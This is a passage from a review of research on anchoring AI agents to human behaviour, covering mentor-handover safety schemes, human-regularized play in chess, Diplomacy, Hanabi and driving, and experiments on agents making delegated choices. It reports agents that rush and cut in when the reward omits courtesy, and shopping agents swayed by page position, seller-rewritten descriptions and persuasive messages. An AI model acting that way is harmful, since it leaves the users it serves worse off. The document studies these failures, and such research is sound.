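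With less strict settings, the program compares each answer with the average of the $s$ lowest probabilities the models give it, and allows up to $R$ attempts. The chance of an unsafe answer is at most $R$ times the average chance among the $s$ safest models, even if no one knows which models those are. Kalai and colleagues tested this with three sources of images, one of which hid a credit card number in every picture. Choosing a source at random would give an unsafe image a third of the time. Over 30 prompts, their method never returned an unsafe image. It abstained on 37% of prompts with a limit of one attempt and on none with a limit of four. The test was deliberately easy, because the unsafe source gave zero probability to every image except its own.

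The method works only if the safe models often give similar probabilities to the same answers. Kalai and colleagues warn that language models may overlap very little on long texts, since there are countless ways to write a paragraph. Overlap is more likely for short answers from a limited range, such as a choice among four tickets, than for emails negotiating a refund.

An agent can instead ask for help whenever a situation is unfamiliar, without keeping track of hypotheses. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, assume that the agent can measure how similar two situations are, and that what a human mentor did in one situation is a good guide to what to do in similar ones. They prove that the agent can then perform nearly as well as its mentor, even where some mistakes are permanent, while asking for help less and less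 often.

However, the agent learns slowly when situations differ in many ways. If $n$ features describe a situation, the limit on the agent's total shortfall over $T$ steps grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. Ignoring constant factors, the limit over a million steps is about 32,000 with one feature and 530,000 with ten. A developer also has to choose a sensible measure of similarity. A poor one might treat two flights at the same price and time as almost identical, even though only one is a self-transfer.

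Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, drop the penalty and use the predictor's open-mindedness to make the agent cautious. Their agent maximizes expected reward. Its actual rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but it starts out believing that a reward of $-L$ is possible, where $L$ is very large. It learns from experience to expect good rewards in familiar situations. After a simple unprecedented event, it can't rule out that every later reward will be $-L$, just as the predictor in the earlier theorem can't rule out that the human will start maximizing the score. When the agent's expected reward falls to $-1$ or below, a trusted mentor takes over.

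Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if $L$ is large enough, the agent will never cause an event that is simple to describe unless a mentor has caused it first. The agent also learns to do about as well as its best mentor while handing over control less and less often. But the required $L$ doubles with each extra bit in the event's description, and so does the limit on how many times the agent may hand over control for safety. Guarding against a 30-bit event takes an $L$ of at least a billion, up to a constant factor. Like the pessimistic imitator, this agent still needs a practical approximation, and Ebtekar and Cohen have not tested one.

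The agent also treats good surprises like bad ones. If an excellent result would be a simple unprecedented event, the agent can't achieve it until a mentor has. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using more capable or more adventurous mentors, provided someone can show that they are safe.

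## Whether staying close to human behaviour costs performance

A human-anchored agent pursues a high score while a penalty or a search rule keeps it near a learned human policy. Even if that policy is good, staying close to it will make the agent pass up some high-scoring actions. In most experiments, human-anchored agents still easily outperform agents that only imitate people. Whether they also perform as well as agents with no anchor depends largely on whether the task involves other people.

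Most of the evidence comes from games and simulated driving, where researchers can count wins and crashes.

### Searching near human moves

Chess programs get much of their strength from search, trying out possible moves and replies before choosing a move. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, combined search with Maia, a family of neural networks that predict human chess moves. Each network they used had learned from roughly 10 million online games between players of similar rating.

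Their program looks ahead 50 times before each move. Each time, it explores the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(a) + c\,H(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{N(a)+1},$$

where $Q(a)$ is the program's current estimate of how good the move is, $H(a)$ is the probability that Maia gives it, $N$ is the number of explorations so far, and $N(a)$ is how many of them began with this move. The constant $c$ sets the strength of the anchor. Suppose $c$ is 2 and the program has explored 36 times. A move that people play half the time gets a bonus of 0.30 even after 19 explorations, while an unexplored move that people play once in a thousand games gets 0.012. The program will therefore ignore the rare move unless the common ones look much worse.

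The program chooses its final move with probability proportional to how often it explored that move. Jacob and colleagues cite a proof that this procedure approximately maximizes estimated value minus a KL divergence penalty whose first argument is the human policy.

The researchers measured how often the program's top move matched the one a person had played. They also ran the experiment in Go, using a network trained on about 73,000 professional games.

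| Players | Imitator alone | With search, best anchor | With search, weak anchor ($c = 0.5$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| Chess, rated 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 50.1% |
| Chess, rated 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go, professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

A moderate amount of search made the program stronger as well as more humanlike. It beat the plain imitator in most games, and at some settings it won more than 90% of them while still predicting people better than the imitator did.

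After adjusting the search's output, Jacob and colleagues found that it also predicted the whole distribution of human moves better. A higher match rate alone could just mean that a model is better at guessing favourites, as with the agent that always books ticket A. Jacob and colleagues left out the first few moves of each chess game and moves that players made with under 30 seconds left. *UniMaia* (2026) explains that researchers commonly do this to reduce noise from prepared openings and time scrambles. The reported match rates are therefore weak evidence of how well these models reproduce the mistakes people make in a hurry.

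Jacob and colleagues tested their chess program's strength against the imitator, not against the best chess engines, which would presumably beat it easily. Their results therefore don't show that a chess program can be anchored to human play without becoming weaker. Programs that learned chess and Go without any human games play far better than any person, so someone who wanted an agent only to win at chess would have no reason to anchor it.

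### What a record of moves leaves out

A model trained to imitate weak players can outplay them by averaging away their errors, but outplaying strong players this way is harder. Jacob and colleagues report that the Maia chess network trained on players rated 1900 to 1999 plays hundreds of rating points below them. In Go, models trained to imitate masters' games reached only a middling expert level.

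Their explanation is that strong players plan ahead. A game record shows the move a player chose but not the lines the player considered and rejected, so a network that doesn't search has to predict the result of that planning from the position alone. Several findings fit this explanation. The strongest Maia network plays as well as the players it learned from in very fast games, where there is little time to plan. Search also improved predictions of strong players more than predictions of weak ones, and the improvement was larger still when a network had to predict players stronger than those it had learned from.

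However, *Chessformer* (2026) notes that networks can reach grandmaster strength without search if they learn from a strong chess program's judgments. Networks that imitate people seem to be limited partly because human records contain so little of the reasoning behind each move. A booking log has the same limitation. If a user compares twenty itineraries before buying one, the log may contain only the purchase, and an agent that learned from it would have to guess which factors the user compared.

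Human-move prediction has improved since these experiments. *Matilda* (2026) describes Maia-3 as the most accurate current predictor and uses it to guide a search. It also reports that retraining the original Maia on a single player raised its match rate by four or five percentage points, but only with at least 5,000 of that player's games. With about 1,000 games, the general model was often better. A newer method, Maia4All, needs only about 20 games because it starts from players who resemble the new one. A booking agent is more likely to have 20 past bookings from a customer than 5,000.

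### When other people have to respond

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe. They all move at once, and a player can hardly win without support from others. In the version researchers usually study, players can't talk, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves.

Programs often learn games through self-play, or training against copies of themselves. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains why this works in chess but can fail in Diplomacy. In a game between two players with directly opposed interests, self-play can find a strategy that won't lose on average against anyone. Diplomacy also requires cooperation, and there may be countless workable conventions for cooperating, of which people use only a few. For example, a program that invented its own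 language in self-play would almost certainly not end up speaking English, however long it trained.

DORA, a Diplomacy program trained without human data, was superhuman in a two-player version of the game but did poorly in the full game when the other players were not copies of itself.

Jacob and colleagues first tested anchoring in Diplomacy with a KL penalty on the program's search. At one strength, the program matched human orders as often as an imitator and scored 1.4 times as much. With a penalty a hundredth as strong, it scored higher and matched human orders more often than a program with no penalty. The advantage in score depended on the penalty's strength. Against a mixed group of programs, the anchored program scored 32.9% with the weak penalty, while an unanchored rival in the same games scored 31.3%. With a penalty ten times as strong, the anchored program scored 29.9% and the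 rival 31.7%.

Bakhtin and colleagues then built anchoring into self-play and entered the resulting program, Diplodocus, in a tournament with 62 people. Each of the 200 games had one program and six people, who didn't know which player was the program. An average player would score about 14%.

| Program | Training | Average score over 50 games |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a stronger anchor | 27% |
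| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a weaker anchor | 26% |
| BRBot | Best response to an imitator | 23% |
| DORA | Self-play without human data | 13% |

With only 50 games each, the standard errors are three or four points, so the tournament shows a clear difference between Diplodocus and DORA but not between Diplodocus and BRBot. Games against other programs gave clearer results: Diplodocus scored 28–29% and BRBot 18%. Starting from human play evidently wasn't enough, since a program that began self-play as a human imitator but had no penalty for drifting away from human play scored only 15%.

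While planning, Diplodocus modelled players as varying in how closely they followed human habits. It then chose its own moves from up to 30 candidates that its trained network rated as likely, with almost no penalty for departing from human habits. An agent can therefore benefit from an accurate model of people without copying their mistakes. For instance, an agent negotiating with a landlord needs to predict how landlords usually react to a low first offer, but it doesn't need to copy its user's tendency to get angry.

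### Guessing what a hint means

Cooperation matters even more in Hanabi, a card game where players see everyone's cards except their own. They give each other limited hints about which cards to play, and the team shares a score of up to 25. A hint often means more than its literal content, so a player who doesn't know the usual conventions can ruin the game.

Jacob and colleagues trained an imitator on about 236,000 two-player games and added search with different penalties. The scores below are for two copies of the same program playing together.

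| Program | Human moves matched | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Imitator | 63.6% | 8.8 |
| Search, $\lambda = 2$ | 62.4% | 21.6 |
| Search, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 56.0% | 23.1 |
| Search, no penalty | 25.3% | 20.2 |

The anchored programs beat the unanchored one, although all of them were pursuing the same score. Each program works out its best move by assuming that its partner will play like the imitator. When neither partner has an anchor, this assumption is wrong for both, whereas the penalty keeps it roughly true.

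The imitator scored low partly because it copied how often people make each move, including blunders. When it always played its most likely move, its score rose from 8.8 to 19.7. Under the same rule, the best anchored program scored 23.7 and the unanchored one only 20.0. But the unanchored method scored 23.5 in a version that searched for only one of the two players and had exact information about which hidden cards were consistent with its partner's play, so the anchor partly made up for a poor model of the game.

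Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, tested a similar approach with real players. Their anchored agent did better than human experts when each played with strangers of varying skill. With expert partners, it also outperformed an agent trained as the best response to an imitator. Hu and colleagues warn that a best response may learn tricks that work only because of the imitator's quirks. Such tricks may baffle real partners, who may even quit because they think the agent makes no sense.

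### Thirty minutes of human driving

Driving requires coordination, and good driving is hard to define as a score. An agent rewarded only for reaching its destination safely might learn to drive there in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. Developers can add terms to the reward, but GIGAFLOW, an earlier system, needed nine separately tuned terms to drive naturally.

In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) tried using a small amount of human driving data instead. Their self-play agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for hitting something or leaving the road. They also trained a network to imitate a few recorded drives, and penalized the agent for departing from that network's behaviour. They gave the agent about 63 years of simulated experience, then tested it on 10,000 unfamiliar nine-second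 traffic scenes in which the other vehicles followed recordings of real traffic.

| Training | Human data | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, no anchor | None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| Anchored self-play | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| Anchored self-play | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Anchored self-play | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
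| Imitation | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 17.9% | 16.8% |
| Imitation | 52 days | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% |

Using 30 minutes to three hours of human data, the anchored agents caused about a third as many collisions as the unanchored agent and fewer than half as many as the imitator trained on 52 days of data. Their collisions were also less severe. Speed changed by more than 15 miles an hour, which brings a substantial risk of serious injury, in 23.3% of the unanchored agent's at-fault collisions and 2.0% of an anchored agent's.

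However, the anchored agents left the road about twice as often as the unanchored one. If we count every collision and every departure from the road equally, the agent with 30 minutes of data totals 3.4%, no better than the unanchored agent's 3.3%, and the agent with three hours does slightly better, at 2.8%. The case for anchoring therefore depends partly on how much it matters who caused a collision.

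The recorded vehicles in this test can't react, so one may drive into the back of an agent that has slowed down sensibly. It therefore makes sense to consider blame, and Cornelisse and colleagues count a collision as the agent's fault only if the other vehicle was in front and the agent was moving towards it. But the recordings also can't show whether real drivers would have understood the agent and made room for it, which is a large part of coordination.

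A further test used simulated drivers that follow simple rules and react to the vehicle ahead. On 200 especially difficult scenes, the unanchored agent caused collisions 4.9% of the time with recorded traffic and 3.8% with the reactive drivers. The agent with three hours of human data had rates of 2.8% and 3.6%, so its advantage over the unanchored agent almost disappeared when the other drivers could respond. The agent with 30 minutes of data kept more of its advantage, at 2.6% and 2.8%.

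The anchored agents also lost their lead over the imitator in the difficult scenes. The imitator caused collisions in 2.7% of these scenes with recorded traffic, but it reached its destination safely on far fewer trips than the anchored agents did.

Practice still mattered more than human data. An agent with a 30-minute anchor caused collisions in 34.6% of the difficult scenes after practising on only 10 different scenes, compared with 2.6% after practising on 50,000. The anchor network completed only 28% of trips safely when it controlled every vehicle, whereas the agent trained with it completed 97%. An agent can evidently learn useful habits from an anchor without picking up most of its faults.

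Cornelisse and colleagues calculated the penalty with the human model first, whereas developers of language models usually put the agent first. Putting the human model first does little to discourage an agent from occasionally doing something that no person would. Jacob and colleagues, who put the agent first in their work on Diplomacy, found that the exact form of the penalty was not critical for their purposes. The form matters much more to a developer who wants to rule out actions that no person would take.

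This work grew out of *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (Cornelisse and Vinitsky, 2024), which also used 30 minutes of human driving but far less simulated experience. With recorded traffic, anchoring cut collisions from 27.3% to 14.7% and raised the share of trips reaching the goal from 67% to 76%. But the anchored agent also left the road more often (9.3%, up from 7.0%), the same trade-off seen in the later work. The imitator had about as many collisions as the anchored agent but reached its goal on only 44% of trips.

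### Anchors that hold an agent back

Cornelisse and colleagues' anchored driving agents took 6.4 seconds on average to finish a trip that took the unanchored agent 3.8. The slower driving was mostly an improvement in traffic, though it would be a serious loss in a race. The unanchored agent rushed, cut in and squeezed through narrow gaps. Anchoring supplied some of the restraint that the reward lacked. The reward didn't account for courtesy, and the training method gave early rewards more weight than later ones, so the unanchored agent had good reason to hurry.

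A poor anchor hurts performance more. With only 10 minutes of human data, the anchored agent had more collisions overall and left the road more often than the unanchored agent. When it drove among copies of itself, the share of trips it completed safely fell from 97% to 94%.

Huynh and Nguyen (2024) describe in *SoftCTRL* how staying close to human driving can reduce performance. A model trained to imitate human drivers learns from situations they got into. Small errors can take a car into situations the drivers never faced, where the model's predictions are unreliable. A KL penalty still pulls the agent towards those predictions and may make it less likely to find better actions. Huynh and Nguyen add a reward for varied actions, which weakens the penalty's effect. In their simulations, the resulting agent had 17% fewer failures than imitation alone and 41% fewer than reinforcement learning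 alone.

The clearest recent case of anchoring falling short is in Hanabi. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) gave developers only 1,858 human two-player games to learn from. It tested each agent over 1,000 games with AI stand-ins for people, which had learned through anchored self-play from more than 100,000 games. The last column measures how badly each agent predicted real human moves, so lower is better.

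| Agent | Uses human data | Average score | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | No | 21.04 | 1.33 |
| Best response to an imitator | Yes | 19.41 | 10.82 |
| Anchored self-play | Yes | 12.76 | 0.96 |
| Plain self-play | No | 10.16 | 12.60 |
| Imitator | Yes | 2.12 | 0.86 |

Off-belief learning trains a sequence of increasingly sophisticated players without using any human games. It beat the anchored agent by more than eight points, even though the test partners had learned in much the same way as the anchored agent. The imitator predicted people best but played worst, so an agent can be good at predicting people without being good at working with them.

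The result shows the limits of an anchor trained on little data more than a flaw in anchoring itself. Anchored self-play still beat both plain self-play and imitation. It also did best among the trained agents in the three-player game, though Dizdarević and colleagues had no off-belief agent for that game. The stand-in partners show what anchoring can do with more data. The imitators they started from scored zero in about 71% of three-player games. After anchored self-play, the partners scored zero in only 0.27% of them, while their rate of matching human moves fell by about eight percentage points.

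Half an hour of driving data was enough to build a useful anchor, but nearly 2,000 games of Hanabi were not. One likely reason is that driving conventions show up in almost every second of ordinary traffic, whereas the meaning of a Hanabi hint depends on the cards and on what has happened so far in the game. An agent that acts for people may likewise need less data for a useful anchor when paying a bill than when negotiating a divorce settlement.

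### A scoreboard for users

These experiments suggest that a human anchor can improve performance when other people have to anticipate what the agent will do, as in traffic or a negotiation. They suggest it can also help when the score leaves out much of what counts as good conduct. An agent that buys a ticket from an airline's website gains little from being predictable, because the website works the same way whether or not the buyer behaves like a person. The argument for anchoring that agent therefore rests almost entirely on what its score leaves out.

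Researchers can't test that argument with games, because a game's score measures everything that matters. A chess program that wins with strange moves has still won. Driving is a better test, since the reward left out courtesy and comfort. But researchers could still count crashes to see how much human data worked best. Developers of booking agents usually have no such measure of whether users are better off.

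A high match rate is not much reassurance either, because an agent that agreed with its user 99% of the time could do all its damage in the remaining 1%. The best chess program in these experiments disagreed with players rated 1900 on nearly half their moves.

A test that measures performance by the proxy score could even rank agents in the wrong order. In the four-flight example, the maximizing agent scores highest, followed by the agent with a KL penalty of $\lambda = 2$ and then the matching agent. A developer who saw only these scores would conclude that staying close to the user's behaviour hurts performance. But if ticket D has a hidden cost of 10, the order reverses when the agents are ranked by what the user gets after that cost.

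## What experiments on delegated choices show

Researchers have begun testing AI agents on choices that people might delegate, such as which film to watch, which toothpaste to buy or how much to pay for a used car. Few of these experiments can show that an agent chose better than its user would have, because there is usually no agreed right answer. Most measure something easier, such as how often the agent and the user agree, or whether irrelevant details change what the agent buys.

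### Sixty thousand people in one model

To match people's choices, an agent has to predict them. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz and colleagues (2025) further trained Llama 3.1, an open language model, to predict what participants chose in 160 psychology experiments. The training data were written records of more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted the choices of participants who weren't in the training data better than specialized psychological models did in nearly every experiment. It still predicted choices well when the tasks were changed, for example when a story was about magic carpets instead of spaceships.

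Binz and colleagues scored Centaur on the probability it gave to each choice that a participant made. A model scores best on this measure by predicting how often people choose each option, not just which one they choose most often. By this standard, Centaur matches people fairly well in laboratory tasks. But nobody delegated a decision to it, so these results don't show whether such a model could improve on people's choices.

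Critics doubt that Centaur reaches its predictions the way people reach their choices. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall up to 256 digits in a memory test, while people usually manage about seven. In *Centaur may have learned a shortcut that explains away psychological tasks* (2025), Xie and Zhu removed the task descriptions but left the participants' earlier responses, and the model could often still predict the next response.

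A booking agent could use the same shortcut. Most people's next trip resembles their last few, so a model could predict most bookings without using the user's current request. It would then fail on unusual trips, such as a first flight with a baby, when that request matters most.

### Past choices against written instructions

An agent that serves one person has far less data than Centaur. Ellis and Huang compared past choices with written instructions, both of which a user can easily supply. Their 267 American participants chose between lotteries in 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them in similar pairs. They later chose from these new pairs themselves, without knowing that Ellis and Huang would compare their choices with the agents' choices. The agents' choices could determine a participant's bonus, which gave people a reason to write useful instructions.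 All the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model.

| What the agent received | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 65% |
| The user's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the user's 13 choices | 73% |
| The user's 13 choices | 74% |

An agent given the user's past choices got about 9.6 of 13 new questions right (74%), slightly more than the roughly 9.2 for an agent given the user's written instructions. An agent that knew nothing about the user still got about 8.5. Two past choices were enough to match the written instructions if they came from the more difficult questions. A standard economic model of attitudes to risk, fitted to the same 13 choices, predicted 75% correctly, so the AI had no advantage over a simple formula.

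The instructions did worse mainly because people found their preferences hard to describe. Participants wrote 239 characters on average, while Claude wrote 1,546 when given the same choices and writing task. Claude's descriptions used the words "expected" and "value" about seven times as often, and they predicted almost as well as the choices themselves. A written description can therefore include the necessary information, but most people left it out. When Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, past choices again did better than people's instructions, although GPT's descriptions were less useful than Claude's.

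Instructions worked especially badly for people whose choices don't fit standard economic theory. Suppose someone prefers a sure $30 to an 80% chance of $40, but prefers a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. Dividing both chances of winning by four reverses their preference, which violates expected utility theory. Participants could show up to four reversals of this general kind. Each reversal was associated with a drop in accuracy of 4.1 percentage points for agents given instructions, but only 2.6 points for agents given past choices. People may find such a pattern hard to describe, or may not know they have it.

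An agent that predicted both of these choices would match this person perfectly. It would have served them well if the reversal reflects a real liking for certainty, but not if it is an error, and choices alone can't show which it is. Ellis and Huang's measure treats whatever the participant later chose as correct, so an agent gets no credit for avoiding an error the participant made. A perfect score may also be impossible, because Ellis and Huang took several of their questions from Agranov and Ortoleva, whose subjects often changed their answers when asked the same question again.

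Their experiment shows that agents can partly match people, but not that they can beat them. Even a very accurate prediction of someone's taste can lead to a bad purchase. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 of the company's employees over a week. One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one the user already owned.

Developers could give an agent both past choices and instructions, but they would have to decide which should prevail. When the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 49%. Users may not be able to make this decision themselves. Ellis and Huang asked participants to pick either an agent given their past choices or one given their instructions. Among those for whom one agent was more accurate, 56% picked it, which is not reliably better than chance.

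### What happens to variety

An agent that always guesses its user's favourite gets a high match rate but removes variety. Someone who watches dramas on most evenings and comedies on the rest would be shown only dramas.

*The Basic B\*\*\*\* Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents narrow people's choices in this way. It measured distinctiveness, or how unpopular a person's choices are with everyone else, and diversity, or how varied one person's choices are. It used both a topical and a psychological measure of diversity. For Facebook pages, the psychological measure was how much the personalities of the pages' followers differed.

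In Matz and colleagues' first study, GPT-4o repeatedly chose between two Facebook pages for each of 1,000 users. Each user already followed both pages, so the researchers compared the agent's choices with random picks from the same pairs. In the second study, 348 people each chose 10 to 15 films, 10 to 15 books and 10 to 15 podcasts from lists of 150. Agents based on GPT-5-mini then chose the same number from the same lists. In both studies, a generic agent had no information about the user and a personalized agent had a description of them. For the second study, another model wrote that description from the user's past messages to ChatGPT.

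The table shows the difference between each agent's choices and the human comparison, as a standardized effect size. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Study and agent | Distinctiveness | Variety of topics | Psychological variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, generic | −0.21 | −0.21 | +0.12 |
| Facebook, personalized | −0.08 | −0.31 | −0.09 |
| Films, books and podcasts, generic | −2.20 | +0.29 | +0.29 |
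| Films, books and podcasts, personalized | +0.74 | About 0 | −0.18 |

The paper's subtitle states that agents reduce both distinctiveness and diversity, but the second study's results are more mixed. The generic agent chose far more popular items than people did, but its choices were slightly more varied. The personalized agent chose less popular items than its users did, from a slightly narrower psychological range. The second study is the better test because it compared the agents with real decisions. The first compared them with random picks between two pages, and people who had to choose might also have favoured certain topics.

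Neither agent matched its users. People with unusual tastes generally didn't get unusual lists from their personalized agents, and people with varied tastes didn't get varied ones. Agents that saw a user's actual choices of films, books or podcasts reflected these differences better, especially when they picked the whole list at once. But they also tended to make less varied choices than agents that read only a general description. Matz and colleagues didn't test whether people would have enjoyed the agents' choices more than their own, so the agents might still have chosen better than their users did.

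Negotiating agents seem to have the opposite effect on variety. For *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra asked each participant to write instructions for two agents, one to buy a used Toyota and one to sell one. The seller could otherwise trade the car in for $18,000, and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000. Participants could test their instructions in simulated negotiations, and they earned more if their agents got better prices. Other participants negotiated in person under the same conditions. The agents' results varied at least as much as the people's.

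Much of this variation came from the participants. Their personal characteristics explained about 17% of it, even though the agents were not told about them. The text of the instructions, converted into numbers for analysis, explained about 63%. Some people were better at instructing an agent, a skill that Imas and colleagues call machine fluency.

The two findings are compatible because only the film agent had to guess what users wanted. If a generic film agent makes the same guess for everyone, everyone gets popular films. The negotiating agents already had the goal, which was the same for all users, and each followed a different strategy that a person had written. Their results varied because some people wrote better strategies than others.

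High variation doesn't show that agents match their users. If one person wants a thriller and another wants a romance, an agent that swaps the two films preserves the variety but gets both choices wrong. In the car negotiations, gender and personality predicted the agents' results, but sometimes in the opposite direction from negotiations between people.

The agents also could not earn more than people do for both the buyer and the seller in the same bargain. At a price $p$, the seller gains $p - 18{,}000$ dollars and the buyer gains $22{,}000 - p$, so together they always gain 4,000, and any extra money for one comes from the other. Agents can increase the total gain only by reaching agreement more often.

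Imas and colleagues report that using better models made little difference, but in Anthropic's office market the model did matter. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, and in two of them each employee had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, instead of Opus 4.5. For the same item, sellers represented by Opus got $2.68 more on average, and buyers represented by Opus paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect.

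The difference may come from how the agents got their instructions. Participants in the car experiment wrote a detailed strategy and could rehearse it, while Anthropic's employees were interviewed for less than ten minutes. A better model may also help most when the other side has a worse one, so giving everyone the better model would cancel the advantage.

Employees with the weaker model didn't seem to notice that they were losing money, and they rated their deals as fair about as often as the others did. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred the results that Haiku got them. So an agent can do worse for its user than an available alternative without the user complaining.

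### Where the product sits on the page

Shopping experiments can test agents more directly, because some details clearly shouldn't affect what they buy. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* placed eight products on a page in two rows of four. In its main experiment, it randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels in 500 scenarios for each of eight product categories, then fitted a statistical model to the agents' purchases.

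The table shows how often each agent would buy a product if all eight were identical, based on that fitted model. An agent that ignored position would buy each one 12.5% of the time.

| Agent | Best position | Bought there | Worst position | Bought there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Top row, second column | 27% | Bottom row, first column | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Top row, first column | 37% | Bottom row, third column | 4% |
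| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Top row, third column | 20% | Bottom row, second column | 6% |

For Claude and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the bottom row to the top made up for roughly doubling its price. Telling the agents to ignore position hardly reduced the effect. Position still influenced their choices when they received a plain ranked list instead of a web page. Gemini's preference changed between versions, with an earlier one favouring the bottom row.

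These agents also didn't reliably choose the best product even in the easiest cases, where there was a single right answer. When products were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 points higher, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it 28.7% of the time and GPT-4.1 about 15%. When one product was slightly cheaper than the rest, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9% of the time. Newer models made fewer such mistakes than older ones, and these agents all date from 2025, so current models may do better.

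Sellers can take advantage of an agent's habits. In another test, an AI seller rewrote one product's description using information about which products the buying agents preferred. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the buying agent, although most individual rewrites had no significant effect. The product hadn't changed, so the extra sales didn't reflect any improvement for buyers.

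*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* had no human shoppers for comparison, and people also tend to favour products at the top of a page. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) includes both agents and people. The researchers tested 17 models on 50 pairs of products, using a system called ABxLab that alters a web page before an agent sees it. They sometimes added a message to one product, such as that it was a best seller. Thirty people also made 50 choices each from the same pairs.

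The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a product's chance of being chosen. It includes five of the 17 models.

| Chooser | Seen first | Higher rating | Lower price | Added message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.0 | 5.0 | 9.4 | 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 37.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2.0 | 48.8 | 33.8 | 31.2 |
| GPT-5 | 16.7 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 13.4 |
| o3 | 13.4 | 77.6 | 15.2 | 7.7 |
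| GPT-4.1 Nano | 88.8 | 2.9 | −0.9 | 0.5 |

Averaged over the four features, the agents' choices shifted by 13 to 31 points, depending on the model, compared with about 7 points for people's choices. With only 30 people, the human figures are rough, and only the effect of messages was statistically significant. But sampling error is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one for ratings.

Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents' choices are strongly biased. This is clearly true of GPT-4.1 Nano, which almost always bought the first product it saw. It is less clear for agents that relied on price and ratings, because they had no other information about what the user wanted. An agent that knows nothing about someone's taste in lamps could reasonably buy the cheaper or better-rated one. The people in the experiment had their own tastes, which may be why price and ratings affected them less.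 But Cherep and colleagues cite evidence that ratings are often a poor guide to quality, so an agent that treats them as decisive may still choose badly.

The evidence on persuasive messages is also weaker than it first appears. Only eight of the 17 models responded to them more strongly than people did. The largest effects, including a 62-point effect for GPT-4o, come from tests in which both products had the same rating and price, and no people took those tests. When two products look equal, even a weak reason can determine the choice. Some messages also contained useful information, such as an offer of a free second item or a warning that the buyer couldn't return the product.

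When Cherep and colleagues tested six models as shopping agents, the agents treated a one-sentence description of the user more like a rule than a preference to weigh against others. Saying that the user didn't trust experts almost eliminated the effect of expert recommendations. When the user was described as "on a tight budget", the agents bought the cheaper product nearly every time and largely ignored ratings.

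Short instructions like those of Ellis and Huang's participants are therefore risky, because an agent that applies them rigidly will miss whatever they leave out, such as the traveller's dislike of long layovers.

### Advisers, coaches and delegates

A user can hand over a decision completely or ask for advice and keep the final say. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) compared these arrangements in a trading game. The 243 participants played in groups of three and traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to different players. They took turns proposing trades, knew only the value of their own chips, and earned a bonus based on their gains.

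Each group played three games with a different kind of AI help in each, always based on Gemini 2.5 Flash:

- An adviser recommended a move, which the player could accept or change.
- A coach commented on a move that the player had already planned.
- A delegate made the move itself, and the player couldn't veto it.

Players could also ignore the AI on any turn. The table shows which kind of help they would choose for another game and how much their groups gained. Gains are a share of the most a group could have earned, and are compared with the results of groups in an earlier study, which had no AI and earned 53.7%.

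| Kind of help | Players who preferred it | Change in group gains |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 44.0% | +0.6 points |
| Coach | 15.2% | +2.6 points |
| Delegate | 19.3% | +8.4 points |
| None | 21.4% | Not applicable |

Players preferred the adviser, but groups earned the most when they had access to the delegate. This is some evidence, but not proof, that delegates do better than people. The delegate's advantage was statistically significant on its own ($p = 0.03$) but not after a correction for testing three kinds of help at once ($p = 0.10$), and the average gain for individual players was not significant.

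If the advantage is real, it came from delegates behaving differently from people. People tend to offer cautious, even swaps, such as one chip for one chip. The delegates proposed larger, less even trades that left both sides better off. About half of the apparent benefit went to players who never used the delegate to make an offer, because they received better offers from those who did. An agent that matched human traders would have been as cautious as they were and would not have produced this benefit.

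The adviser used the same model, but players sent its offers unchanged only about 71% of the time. Zhu and colleagues think players' changes removed many of the complicated trades that would have earned the most. The coach had even less influence. After hearing its comments, players kept their original offer about 70% of the time and their original answer to someone else's offer 96% of the time.

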